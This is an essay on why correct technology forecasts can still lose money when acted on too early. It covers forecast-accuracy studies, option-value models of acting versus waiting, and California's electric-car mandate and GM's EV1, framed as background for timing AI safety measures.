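# The costs of acting too early on correct technology forecasts, and the timing of AI safety measures

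## What it means to be right too early

In 2023 the State of AI Report, a yearly survey of artificial intelligence (AI) published by an investor, predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single AI model. The editors marked the prediction as a miss a year later, but the spending came after that, according to the report's *Predictions* page. The editors lost only a point on their scorecard. A company that made the same mistake about timing, and took out a one-year loan to build computers for that group, would have lost much more.

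People who correctly foresee a technological change sometimes act on it years too soon and lose money, supplies or credibility. This happened to the builders of early electric cars, the telecom companies of the late 1990s and some of the governments that stockpiled supplies for pandemics. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, now faces the same risk. Governments, companies and donors have to decide when to fund safety research and when to write rules, but experts disagree about when such systems will arrive.

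### What, how fast and by what date

Suppose a city announces a new railway station, and somebody decides to open a café across the road. The plan depends on a forecast with three parts. The first is that trains will stop there and passengers will want coffee. The second is the opening date, say the first of March in two years' time. The third is the pace of growth, or how many years the station will take to go from two hundred passengers a day to five thousand. The owner can be right about the first two and still go broke because passenger numbers take six years to build up.

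The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list timing and rate of diffusion (how quickly users adopt a technology) as separate items in their definition of a technology forecast. People don't usually separate them in ordinary talk. "Electric cars are coming" can mean that one will be on sale, that a tenth of buyers will choose one, or that petrol stations will close, and these may happen decades apart.

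A forecast's *timing error* is the gap between the date it gives for a change and the date the change arrives. The change may come earlier or later than forecast. A forecast with no date has no timing error, but it is of little use to anyone who must decide when to act. The State of AI Report defends its one-year deadline by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

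### When an action is premature

A *premature action* is a costly step taken so long before a correctly foreseen change that whoever took it does not recover the cost. Suppose someone opens a café beside a planned station. If the city cancels the station, the owner acted on a wrong forecast, so the action was not premature in this sense. If the station opens on time and the café fails because its coffee is bad, the cause is poor management rather than timing. Real cases are harder to classify because a company that fails ahead of its market has usually also borrowed too much or hired badly. Calling it premature therefore involves a judgement about what would have happened if it had had more time.

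A broadly correct forecast can still lead to loss. Demand may grow as predicted but too slowly to repay debts when they fall due, which is roughly what happened to the telecom networks. The technology may also lack a *complement*, something else it needs to be useful. Electric cars, for example, lacked a good battery for most of a century. Similarly, a café opened near a planned station may lack customers even if the station opens on schedule, because the footbridge to the café's side of the tracks is still waiting for funding.

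The last way to be right too early concerns protection more than profit. A household in a river valley buys flood insurance, pays for four dry years, stops paying, and is flooded in the fifth. The forecast of a flood was correct, but it didn't specify a year. Some pandemic stockpiles also lapsed before they were needed. Waiting to buy insurance would not have solved the problem, because the flood could as easily have come in the first year. The household needed to keep paying or find insurance cheap enough to keep.

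### Four things that decide how long one can wait

The *carrying cost* of an investment is what its owner pays each year in interest, upkeep and replacement before the investment is needed. For the café, it is mostly rent and wages. If these total $40,000 a year and the owner has $80,000 left after fitting the place out, the café can last two years without customers.

*Shelf life* is how long a purchase, a rule or a piece of research stays usable. Milk lasts a week and an espresso machine perhaps ten years. A rule can become useless before it is needed if people have stopped using the equipment it describes.

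*Lead time* is how long a measure takes from the decision until it works. For the café, the lease, kitchen and licence might take nine months. An owner who waits for the crowd to appear before starting will lose customers to competitors during those months. Lead time is the main reason people act early, and it means that waiting also has a downside.

*Residual value* is what an early investment is still worth after its first owner has failed or given up. Suppose a café closes because it opened too long before the passengers it was meant to serve arrived. The counter, plumbing and licence remain, and a second owner can buy them for a tenth of their original cost, open the week the passengers arrive, and do well.

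Because of that second owner, an action can be premature for the investor and well timed for society. The first owner lost everything, but the passengers got their coffee on the first busy morning instead of nine months later, and they got it cheaply because nobody had to earn back the full price of the kitchen. Whether society gained overall depends on whether that benefit exceeds what the first owner spent, including two years' rent on an empty site. If the first owner leaves nothing useful behind, society loses too. An action can also be well timed for the investor but premature for society, as when a founder sells out at the top of a boom and the buyers and the public are left with something nobody will need for a decade.

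Together, these quantities set a two-year window. The café owner who signs today succeeds only if the passengers arrive between nine months from now (the lead time) and two years and nine months from now (the lead time plus the years the savings can cover). For a purchase that spoils, the window ends when the money or the shelf life runs out, whichever is first. Whether two years is long enough depends on how far off forecasts of dates usually are.

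### How far forecasts miss the date

A few researchers have checked old technology forecasts for accuracy. The best-known study is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013). New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts its sample at 310 forecasts, and that of a 2012 follow-up at 1,055. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. According to the summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), about 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14% of those looking further.

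Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. They also found that experts did best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on numerical data did best at predicting when. The person best placed to tell an investor that a market will exist may therefore be a poor guide to the year in which to enter it.

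Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, then commissioned a member of the same team to study only forecasts of ten years or more. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. About 35% passed the same 30% test, as did 37% of the 128 technology forecasts. Unlike in the earlier study, forecasts of more than twenty years passed about as often as forecasts of ten. Part of the reason may be that the test allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A thirty-year forecast can be nine years out and still pass, but almost any café that opened nine years too early would fail.

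The number of years by which forecasts missed is more informative than the pass rates. Mullins could calculate it for 236 forecasts whose events had occurred, and the average was about six years.

| How the forecast was made | Events that occurred | Average miss, in years | Average lean, in years (minus: the event came sooner than forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 63 | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| Trends in numerical data | 52 | 5.4 | +0.6 |
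| Scenarios and gaming | 64 | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| Trends described in words | 25 | 7.3 | −0.4 |
| Expert opinion | 19 | 10.1 | −6.3 |

(Two other methods, with only 13 events between them, are left out.) Apart from expert forecasts, the methods showed little bias towards dates that were too early or too late. The experts' dates were on average six years too late, which is the opposite of the error that ruins early investors. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study, and some were worded so loosely that the predicted thing already existed. For instance, one forecast was for a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but armies had had the bazooka since 1942. The experts also did not do well at predicting whether something would happen at all. Of their 58 forecasts, 19 had come true at some date, compared with 52 of the 78 based on numerical trends.

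A larger problem with the finding that forecasts lean neither early nor late is that an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins kept for the statistics, 187 had no arrival date to measure. Some of these were plain wrong. Others may yet come true, and their dates were too early by a margin that is still growing. The even balance therefore holds only among changes that have already arrived, and the averages leave out anyone who invested in one of the others. The true errors probably lean further towards "too early" than these averages suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

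The reliability of the 2018 study is also disputed, most sharply by Open Philanthropy, which paid for it. The organisation's 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, concludes that we can learn very little from past long-range forecasts. Most were vague, few stated how confident the forecaster was, and there is rarely a simple baseline for judging how difficult a correct forecast was. Muehlhauser objects in particular that the 2018 study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first occur around a given year, which many were not, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. His caution seems right for the study's comparison between methods, but its rough estimate that forecasts of a decade or more missed by several years is harder to dismiss.

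Other reviews of past forecasts also found that dates are hard to predict, and they suggest which technologies are hardest to date. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future*, had a panel judge 100 innovations that two futurists had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely, though forecasts about computers and communications did much better, at about 80%. Researchers in Moscow reviewed 647 observations on 167 topics from decades of Japanese expert surveys on transport and found about 25% accurate, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. Accuracy was lowest for technologies just entering practical use or going through their first improvements, and higher for those in early research or already spreading. This is a problem for investors, because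 a technology starts to look like a business at about the time it enters practical use.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from military technology. Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies*, put it at 76% or better, depending on the definition. The definition explains much of the gap. In the 2018 study, a forecast counted as true if, by 2020, a system anywhere in the developed world had passed its qualification tests, was on sale, or was in even experimental use, even if it had arrived fifteen years earlier or nobody had bought it in quantity. By this standard, forecasters look good at predicting which technologies will exist, but the study provides little evidence about how well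 they predict the pace of development.

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Participants in a large forecasting tournament on existential risk expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Even if timing errors averaged zero across many forecasts, someone preparing for one particular change would still face the error in that forecast, which may be large and in either direction.

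### The trouble with choosing cases afterwards

Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works cite a few old predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly. Either side can find such examples. Stories about people who were right too early are even more selective, because they include only cases in which the forecast came true and the person who acted on it early failed. They leave out forecasts that proved wrong, which are remembered as mistakes, and early actors who succeeded, who are remembered as visionaries.

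A historian who studies only investors ruined by acting too early can't tell how common such cases are. In an invented example, 100 investors each act on a different forecast. Forty of the forecasts never come true. Of the sixty investors whose forecasts are right, forty make a profit and twenty run out of money before the change arrives. Being too early has ruined one in five of all the investors, or one in three of those whose forecasts were right. If the historian studies only those twenty, early action will appear to have failed every time, and it would appear the same if there had been only two.

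Whether a forecast counts as wrong or premature also depends on when the cases are collected. In 1950, the people who had backed electric cars fifty years earlier looked wrong. They began to look premature only much later. Some forecasts that look plainly wrong today will also come to look premature, but others never will, and there is no way to tell in advance which are which.

Measuring how often early action fails requires a list of early actors drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, such as every firm that entered a new industry in a given year, and a record of what happened to each. The scoring studies come close to this for forecasts, since they take whole documents and check as many predictions as they can, but they did not track who had spent money based on those predictions. Famous failures can't show how often early action fails, though they can show how a loss came about and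 whether a longer lease, a cheaper store or a later start would have prevented it.

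## How to calculate whether to act now or wait

Someone who expects a disaster but doesn't know when it will happen only needs to compare buying protection now with waiting a year and then deciding again. The comparison requires an estimate of the yearly risk and a few prices.

### A rule for one more year

Suppose a town expects its river to flood badly once, at some unknown date. The flood would do $2,000 million of damage (D), and a wall would prevent all of it. The wall costs $200 million to build (K) and $6 million a year to maintain (m), and the town borrows at 4% interest (r). Some kinds of protection also wear out, and d is the share that the town must replace each year. For a good wall, d is zero. The *hazard rate* (h) is the chance per year that the flood comes, given that it has not come yet.

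If the town waits a year, it saves the wall's carrying cost, (r + d)K + m. Here that is $8 million in interest plus $6 million in upkeep, or $14 million.

Waiting also carries a risk. With probability h, the flood comes during the year and the town loses D. It then no longer needs the wall, because the one flood it expected has been and gone, so its net loss is D − K, or $1,800 million. On average, waiting costs h(D − K). The town should therefore build now when

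h(D − K) > (r + d)K + m

The formula is exact for very short waits and close enough for a one-year wait. Dividing 14 by 1,800 gives a break-even hazard rate of about 0.8% a year, or one flood in roughly 130 years. The town should build if the hazard rate is higher than that.

Now suppose the town can't build a wall and must buy inflatable barriers instead. They cost the same and work as well, but their rubber has a shelf life of three years, so the town replaces a third of them each year (d = 1/3). Waiting a year would then save almost $81 million, and the break-even hazard rate rises to about 4.5%, or one flood in 22 years. A 2% chance of a flood each year would justify the wall but not the barriers.

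The rule rests on several assumptions, some of which are easy to relax. If the wall prevented only half the damage, D would be $1,000 million and the break-even rate 1.75%. If the price of walls were falling by 10% a year, waiting would save another $20 million and the rate would be 1.9%. If floods could recur, the town would want a wall even after the first one, so waiting could never save it the full price and the rate would fall to 0.7%. The rule also assumes that the wall protects the town from the day of purchase. A real wall takes time to build, so the town must order it earlier. Finally, the rule treats a loss of $2,000 million as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $200 million. A town that could not recover from the flood should use a larger D than the repair bill.

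### When the hazard rate changes

If the hazard rate is constant, the town should build today or not at all. If the rate is rising, the town can calculate when to build. Suppose the rate is 0.5% now and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each year. The wall becomes worth building in just over a year, but the barriers only after about sixteen years, by which time there is roughly a one in three chance that the flood has already come. A town that waited to build the barriers and was flooded in year twelve would look negligent, even though waiting was the correct decision on these numbers.

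The rule can mislead when the danger is about to pass. If the hazard rate is 5% this year and zero afterward, building now is better than building next year, but the town should do neither, because it would spend $206 million to avoid an average loss of $100 million. When the danger is falling, the town has to compare the total cost with the total risk, not just one year's worth of each.

A run of quiet years can raise or lower the hazard rate. If a panel of engineers is sure that the flood will come within twenty years, with each year equally likely, it puts the chance at 5% in the first year. After ten dry years only ten possible years remain, so the chance in the next year is 10%. A second panel might think it equally likely that the danger is 10% a year or that there is no danger at all. It also starts at 5%, but ten dry years make it doubt that the danger exists, and its estimate falls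 to about 2.6%. The town should keep replacing its rubber barriers if it accepts the first panel's estimate, but let them wear out if it accepts the second's.

### What waiting can teach

The rule leaves out what the doubters learn by waiting. *Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Economists developed the idea for decisions about wilderness before they applied it to factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions whose benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, in which a landowner can develop a piece of land now or decide later, when its value is known.

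In an invented example, developed land will be worth 60 in the later period, while preserved land will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. An owner who compares only the averages, 60 and 50, develops now. An owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which yields 80 on average. The option value is therefore 20, the difference between 80 and 60, and early development makes sense only if it earns at least that much more in the meantime than preservation does.

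Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in 1974. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) describes his result as a prediction that people will take a more reversible position today if they expect to know more before making later choices. The paper's experiment strongly supported this prediction.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. The lecture notes *TIØ 1* work through one of its examples. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 today, and from next year they will sell permanently for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the right to delay is worth $173.

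If the company waited a year and learned nothing, it would still build, but the plan would be worth only $545. Fisher concludes that the right to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the wilderness and factory models are therefore equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, a reply to a later version of that argument, disputes this. It splits the value of delay in the factory model into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself, which exists even when nothing is uncertain. In the widget example, postponement alone loses $55, but the information is worth more than that. If factories were getting cheaper fast enough, postponement alone would be profitable.

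Learning can also reverse the answer for the town. Suppose the river is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 4% chance of flooding each year, or safe. The average hazard rate is 2%, well above the 0.8% that justifies a wall. But engineers can survey the river and find out in a year which it is. The town can build now, or wait and build only if the river is dangerous. The table gives the average cost of each plan in millions of dollars, excluding later upkeep that is the same in both.

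| | Build now | Wait for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| The flood would cost 2,000 and the survey takes one year | 206 | 132 |
| The same, but the flood would cost 6,000 | 206 | 212 |
| The same as the top row, but the survey takes five years | 227 | 239 |

With the original numbers, waiting is clearly better, and would remain so even if the survey cost up to $74 million. The town should build at once if the flood would do three times the damage, or if the survey would take five years, because five years of exposure to flooding would cost more than the survey's information is worth. The size of the loss matters much more here than it did before. At a known hazard rate of 2%, a wall is worth building against any loss above $900 million. When a one-year survey is available, the town should build without waiting for it only if the loss would exceed about $5,700 million.

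So "we should wait until we know more" is a good argument only if somebody can say what they will find out and roughly when. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, likewise argues that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

### Money that is gone and damage that stays

The town can't recover the money it spends on a wall it turns out not to need, which is a reason to wait. It also can't undo flood damage, which is a reason to build now. Economists call both of these irreversibilities.

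Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a country that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does an expected $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment, and 2% of the stock disappears naturally each year. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion, which could not be recovered. At 4% interest, the benefit of ending them now is $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now. But in ten years the country will learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely, and if it waits until then, it will act only if the figure is $30.

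Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because the country pays later or not at all. It also costs $1.243 billion in extra pollution. About two-thirds of that comes from the ten years of delay, and the rest comes from later pollution if the damage proves low and the country never acts. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million.

If Pindyck instead assumes that only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year and changes nothing else, the extra pollution costs $1.492 billion, the saving stays the same, and the country should act now. Pindyck attributes the changed result to the greater irreversibility of the damage, which explains only part of it. A pollutant that stays longer also does more harm in total, so the ordinary benefit of the policy rises from $2.5 billion to $3.0 billion.

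More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in this example. If the damage will be either nothing or $40 a ton, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. Waiting gains even though the worst case is worse, because the country will act in that case whether it waits or not. If the pollutant turns out to be harmless, waiting will have saved the country from spending $2 billion on it, and the wider spread makes the loss it avoids larger.

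Uncertainty about future damage can make it worth waiting much longer to act. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models a country that can act at any time, while the damage per ton drifts at random by about 20% a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the country act once the damage reached $16 a ton, but with the drift it should wait until $32. If the drift is 40% a year, it should wait until almost $60. These results assume that the country never reverses the policy and can't recover any of its cost, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme. A government that can repeal a rule and stop paying for it loses less by acting early.

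The kind of uncertainty also matters. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, add a planner who does not know whether the damage per ton is trending up or down and has to infer it from incoming data. Larger random swings make the planner wait longer, as in Pindyck's model. A stronger trend, in either direction, makes the planner act sooner on average. The planner should act once it is confident enough that the trend is upward, and the confidence required rises over time.

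Whether irreversible spending or irreversible harm matters more depends largely on how long each lasts. In a review of the research, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) reports that the answer depends on how fast the pollutant decays compared with the equipment bought to reduce it, and on how much good the reduction is likely to do. Unrecoverable spending matters more when harm builds slowly, because people can still change course later. Several studies of global warming reached this conclusion and favoured weaker action at the start.

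The risk of catastrophe can reverse the answer, but only if early action makes catastrophe less likely. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution may cause a collapse that permanently destroys all welfare. In that model, people should pollute less now if the hazard rate rises steeply with the stock of pollutant, but more if the hazard rate is the same whatever they do, because restraint then gains them nothing. Caution is also the right policy in a model by Tsur and Zemel, where disaster strikes once pollution passes an unknown level.

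Pindyck concluded in 2006 that the research could not settle whether to act on global warming at once or go slowly. The studies that favoured early action had mostly assumed a catastrophe rather than inferring one from evidence, while those that favoured delay had left catastrophe out. The results of such models therefore depend largely on what the modeller assumes about catastrophe, and models of when to restrain AI have the same problem.

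### A small trial

There is sometimes an option between paying in full and doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to build AI into its operations while AI keeps improving. (Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies.) The company can install a system now, wait, or run a pilot.

If a company installs an AI system now, it pays 2 and starts earning at once, but the system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. If it waits, it pays nothing now, sees how good AI has become by the next period, and installs a system only if that is profitable. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing yet, but it teaches staff to prepare data, check results and reorganise their work, which raises the company's ability to use AI from 0.8 to 1.2. Earnings equal this ability multiplied by the quality of AI, which is 1 today. To cover the installation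 cost of 2, a company that has only waited therefore needs AI to become at least 2.5 times as good, while a company that has run a pilot needs it to become only about 1.7 times as good.

A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than it adds, on average, to the value of the later decision. In one of Tewari's examples, the pilot costs 0.12 and the company expects AI to become 1.8 times as good, though the improvement could be much larger or smaller. The pilot then adds about 0.22, so it is worth running. If the company expects AI to become only 1.4 times as good, the pilot adds about 0.02, which is less than it costs.

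Whether the company should install a system now depends mostly on how easily it can upgrade. If it expects AI to become 1.8 times as good, a system that captures a fifth of the later improvement is worth −0.098, compared with 0.117 for the pilot and 0.014 for waiting. A system that captures four-fifths is worth 0.358, so the company should install it without a pilot. Faster expected progress can also be a reason to run the pilot first. If the company expects AI to become 2.4 times as good, the hard-to-upgrade system is still worth only 0.016, but the pilot is worth 0.726.

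Tewari's numbers are illustrative and not estimated from real companies. The model also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. The company finds out how good AI has become whether or not it runs a pilot, so it gains only skill from running one. In the town example, the engineers learn from the survey whether the river is dangerous, but they don't get better at building walls. Many real trials provide some skill and some information.

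A trial does not always keep a choice open. A *real option* is the right, but not the duty, to go ahead with a project later. Tewari, following a 2004 paper by Adner and Levinthal, gives three conditions for one: the right must be credible, the possible loss must be limited, and there must be a meaningful decision at the end. Suppose the town builds a short test section of its wall. If the council will build the rest whatever the test shows, the test section is just the slow start of construction. If nobody has said what result would end the project, the test may go on for years and become a permanent expense. Tewari therefore advises companies to decide beforehand which results would lead them to go ahead and which would lead them to stop. They should also ask which lessons will still be useful after the technology changes, because even a polished demonstration has almost no option value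 if it teaches the staff only the quirks of this year's AI model.

The limit on losses is harder to meet for protection than for a product. Tewari's company can lose only what it spends on its pilot, plus any customers it loses to faster competitors. The town stays exposed to the flood while its test runs, so the cost of the test includes h(D − K) for every year it takes.

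## Missing components: electric cars from 1900 to 2026

To be useful, an electric car needs somewhere to charge and a battery that is light, cheap and durable enough, whereas a flood wall works as soon as the town finishes it. People correctly predicted that drivers would one day use electric cars, but they repeatedly misjudged when that battery would be ready.

### The first electric cars

In 1900 battery-powered cars outsold petrol cars in the United States, according to The Henry Ford's *General Motors' EV1* (2015). They made up more than a third of the roughly 4,200 cars built in American factories that year, slightly fewer than steam cars. By the late 1920s they had almost disappeared, largely because petrol holds far more energy per pound than a battery and so takes a car much farther. Charging was also difficult outside the cities, since most American homes still had no electricity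 in 1910.

The Electric Vehicle Company, founded in 1897, tried to avoid both problems by running taxis. Its New York cabs returned to a central garage, where staff swapped flat batteries for charged ones. The company went bankrupt in 1907, but the battery was only one of its troubles. It had also expanded too fast and fought the makers of petrol cars over a patent.

Ninety years later the battery was still far behind. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, report that an ordinary lead-acid battery in 1990 stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 2,000 for petrol. (The petrol figure presumably allows for the energy that an engine wastes.)

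### California sets a date

In 1988, ozone around Los Angeles exceeded the federal standard on 176 days, and California risked losing federal money for roads. The California Air Resources Board doubted that cleaner petrol engines would be enough. In September 1990 it required that 2% of the new cars each large carmaker sold in the state produce no exhaust from 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The rule covered seven companies at first. A company that fell short could buy credits from another or pay a fine of $5,000 per car.

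The board's staff had recently studied battery cars and found little promise in them. They changed their minds because of the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype that General Motors (GM) unveiled in January 1990. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said it could reach 60 miles per hour in eight seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. He also said its batteries would need replacing about every 20,000 miles, at a cost of $1,500. Don Drachand, who ran the board's vehicle emissions division, drove the car with his staff and was very impressed.

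Collantes and Sperling interviewed about 50 people involved in the decision. The staff chose 2% for 1998 because it seemed feasible, and added the higher quotas to show commitment. They expected that at 10% the market would grow without further help. GM expected the Impact to make up about 0.5% of its sales. The staff's best estimate was that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol car, and at most $3,500 more. They assumed that savings on maintenance would roughly pay for new batteries, and they did not study how many people would buy one of these cars. Andrew Wortman, a board member with an industry background, warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on batteries every 15 months. Nobody seconded his motion to remove the quotas, and the board passed the programme 8–0, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars*.

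Someone from the car industry complained to the researchers that the board was "mandating a new technology, and volume, and a schedule". In other words, the board had turned a forecast of what would happen, how fast and by what date into requirements.

The board had some reason to ignore such complaints, because carmakers had often called a standard impossible and then met it. But those earlier standards relied mostly on the catalytic converter, a fairly simple device that cleans exhaust. *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) describes how regulators used to ask the converter's suppliers what carmakers could achieve in three to five years. The new rule set requirements eight years ahead and relied on a battery that no supplier could yet make.

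### The battery falls behind schedule

In 1994 staff at the California Air Resources Board still expected a commercially viable electric car by 1998, according to the board's *Air Resources Board Urged to Keep "Zero-Emission" Standards on Track*. They also thought that within three to five years it would cost no more to own than an ordinary car.

The most capable rechargeable battery at the time was nickel-metal hydride, and a small firm called Ovonic held its main patents. Eisler found that Ovonic was charging about $6,000 per kilowatt-hour for prototypes, or well over $100,000 for one car. A government-backed research consortium had set a target of $150 per kilowatt-hour. By mid-1995 GM doubted that the first production batteries would cost less than $500 per kilowatt-hour, or $15,000 for a 30-kilowatt-hour battery.

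Ovonic also had technical problems that money could not quickly solve. Its batteries overheated and lost charge while the car was parked. The firm kept changing the chemistry to fix both faults, so nobody could establish how long a battery would last. An electric car's battery is a chain of many small cells, and one bad cell can stop the whole chain, so Ovonic needed a much more consistent manufacturing process than makers of ordinary car batteries did.

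In December 1995, a panel of four battery experts told the board that advanced batteries could be ready for trials by 1998 but probably not for commercial cars until 2000 or 2001, according to *Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (1996) in the EPRI Journal, a magazine of the electric utilities' research institute. The 2% quota required at least 20,000 electric cars in 1998.

In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. Its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (1996) explains that selling large numbers of cars with lead-acid batteries might "poison" the market by disappointing buyers, and that a failed launch could delay electric cars by far more than five years. It adds that even if Ovonic's joint venture with GM made 20,000 batteries in 2001, as planned, that would be enough for fewer than half of the cars required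 that year.

This was a good argument for waiting by the standard of the town and its river survey, because the board knew what it hoped to learn and roughly when, and it reduced the harm from delay. In return for the cancelled quotas, the seven carmakers agreed to test advanced batteries in customers' cars and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country from 2001, which would make up for the lost pollution cuts. The California Air Resources Board's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB* gives the number of test cars as up to 3,750, though Eisler gives 1,800. The same announcement assured Californians that they would have more than 800,000 electric cars by 2010.

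The board's mistake was to keep a fixed date for the 10% quota just after its experts had corrected the previous one. *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), the report of a second panel, estimated that at the production volumes needed for 2003, a nickel-metal hydride battery would cost $9,500 to $13,000 and give a typical car a range of only 75 to 100 miles. Even in mass production, advanced batteries would cost about $5,000 too much for an electric car to match a petrol car's lifetime cost. Lithium-ion batteries, the type that later succeeded, lasted only two to four years. The panel thought a breakthrough on cost was unlikely for another six to eight years.

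The board then weakened its requirements further. In 1998 it had agreed to give partial credit for hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with a small battery and electric motor. Automotive Fleet (2003) reports that GM, DaimlerChrysler and the US Justice Department won a court order against the programme in 2002. In 2003 the board rewrote the rule so that companies could rely more on hybrids and hydrogen fuel-cell cars. It did not substantially tighten the requirements for battery cars until 2012, after companies had begun selling them on a commercial scale. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, first exceeded 10% of new-car sales in California in 2021, eighteen years after the original rule's deadline.

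### What the EV1 cost

GM turned the Impact into the EV1 and launched it in December 1996, nine months after the board cancelled the early quotas. It built 1,117, leased them to drivers and took them back by the end of 2003. The programme lost between $700 million and $1 billion, according to The Day's *GM's pioneering EV1 was doomed almost from the start*. That is roughly $630,000 to $900,000 per car.

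Early signs of public interest had been misleading. When GM invited people in Los Angeles to test its electric car, more than 7,000 responded in the first week, and the board's staff cited this in 1994 as evidence of demand. GM leased 288 EV1s in the car's first year. Volunteering for a test was free, but leasing the two-seater, which had a range of at most 95 miles, cost about $480 a month in California.

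Steve Tarnowsky, a GM engineer who worked on the EV1, told The Day that it was "too far ahead of the market, technology and infrastructure". That would make it a clear example of premature action. But Eisler argues that Jack Smith, who became GM's chief executive in 1992, used the EV1 to undermine California's rule. GM would make a few excellent but very expensive cars, and regulators would conclude that battery cars could not be profitable. If so, GM spent part of the EV1 money on fighting a regulation and did not simply misjudge the timing.

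Eisler's evidence comes largely from the papers of Ovonic's founder, Stanford Ovshinsky, and of Robert Stempel, the GM chief executive whom Smith replaced. Both had reason to resent GM, and GM has kept its records closed. GM may well have wanted the car to fail, but judging by the independent panel's figures, it would probably have lost money on the car anyway.

The EV1 project was of some use to later electric cars. In 2021 more than 80 people from the project still worked at GM, many of them on new electric models, and others had gone to Tesla, Lucid and Rivian. Later cars also used several of the EV1's features, including a heat pump and a battery built into the car's structure. But in 2000 GM sold its share of the battery joint venture with Ovonic to the oil company Texaco, and Eisler writes that this left the knowledge of how to make large nickel-metal hydride batteries in "industrial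 limbo". The knowledge gained from a failed investment is of little use to others if its next owner does not want to develop it.

### Whether the California rule was worth it

The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that the rule depended too much on one very advanced technology and had done little to make battery cars cheaper or better. When the batteries fell short of expectations, the state kept changing its requirements, which left companies unsure what to invest in. The institute recommended that future rules not favour a particular technology.

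That advice would not have prevented the problem. California law already required the board to be neutral. The rule required cars with no exhaust and never mentioned batteries, but only a battery car could meet that standard. Giving credit for partial progress, as the board later did with hybrids, would have made more difference than neutral wording.

Turrentine and Kurani (2000), at the University of California, Davis, judged the rule much more favourably. In *Progress in Electric Vehicle Technology and Electric Vehicles from 1990 to 2000*, they credit it with much of the decade's rapid progress, because it promised a market to companies that developed the technology. They had made a similar case in *Advances in electric vehicle technology from 1990 to 1995*, using data on vehicle performance, patents and new research consortia. The electric utilities' research institute paid for that earlier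 report, and utilities stood to sell more electricity. Progress after the rule also doesn't prove that the rule caused it. The board's staff noted in 1994 that electric motors had become far lighter and more efficient since 1985, and some of that improvement must have come before the rule.

The 2000 battery panel estimated that leading developers had invested more than $500 million in electric-car batteries in five years. Several important programmes had closed, largely because their sponsors no longer expected a market. But the panel had little doubt that work on electric-car batteries had directly helped hybrids, which needed only 5% to 50% as much battery capacity.

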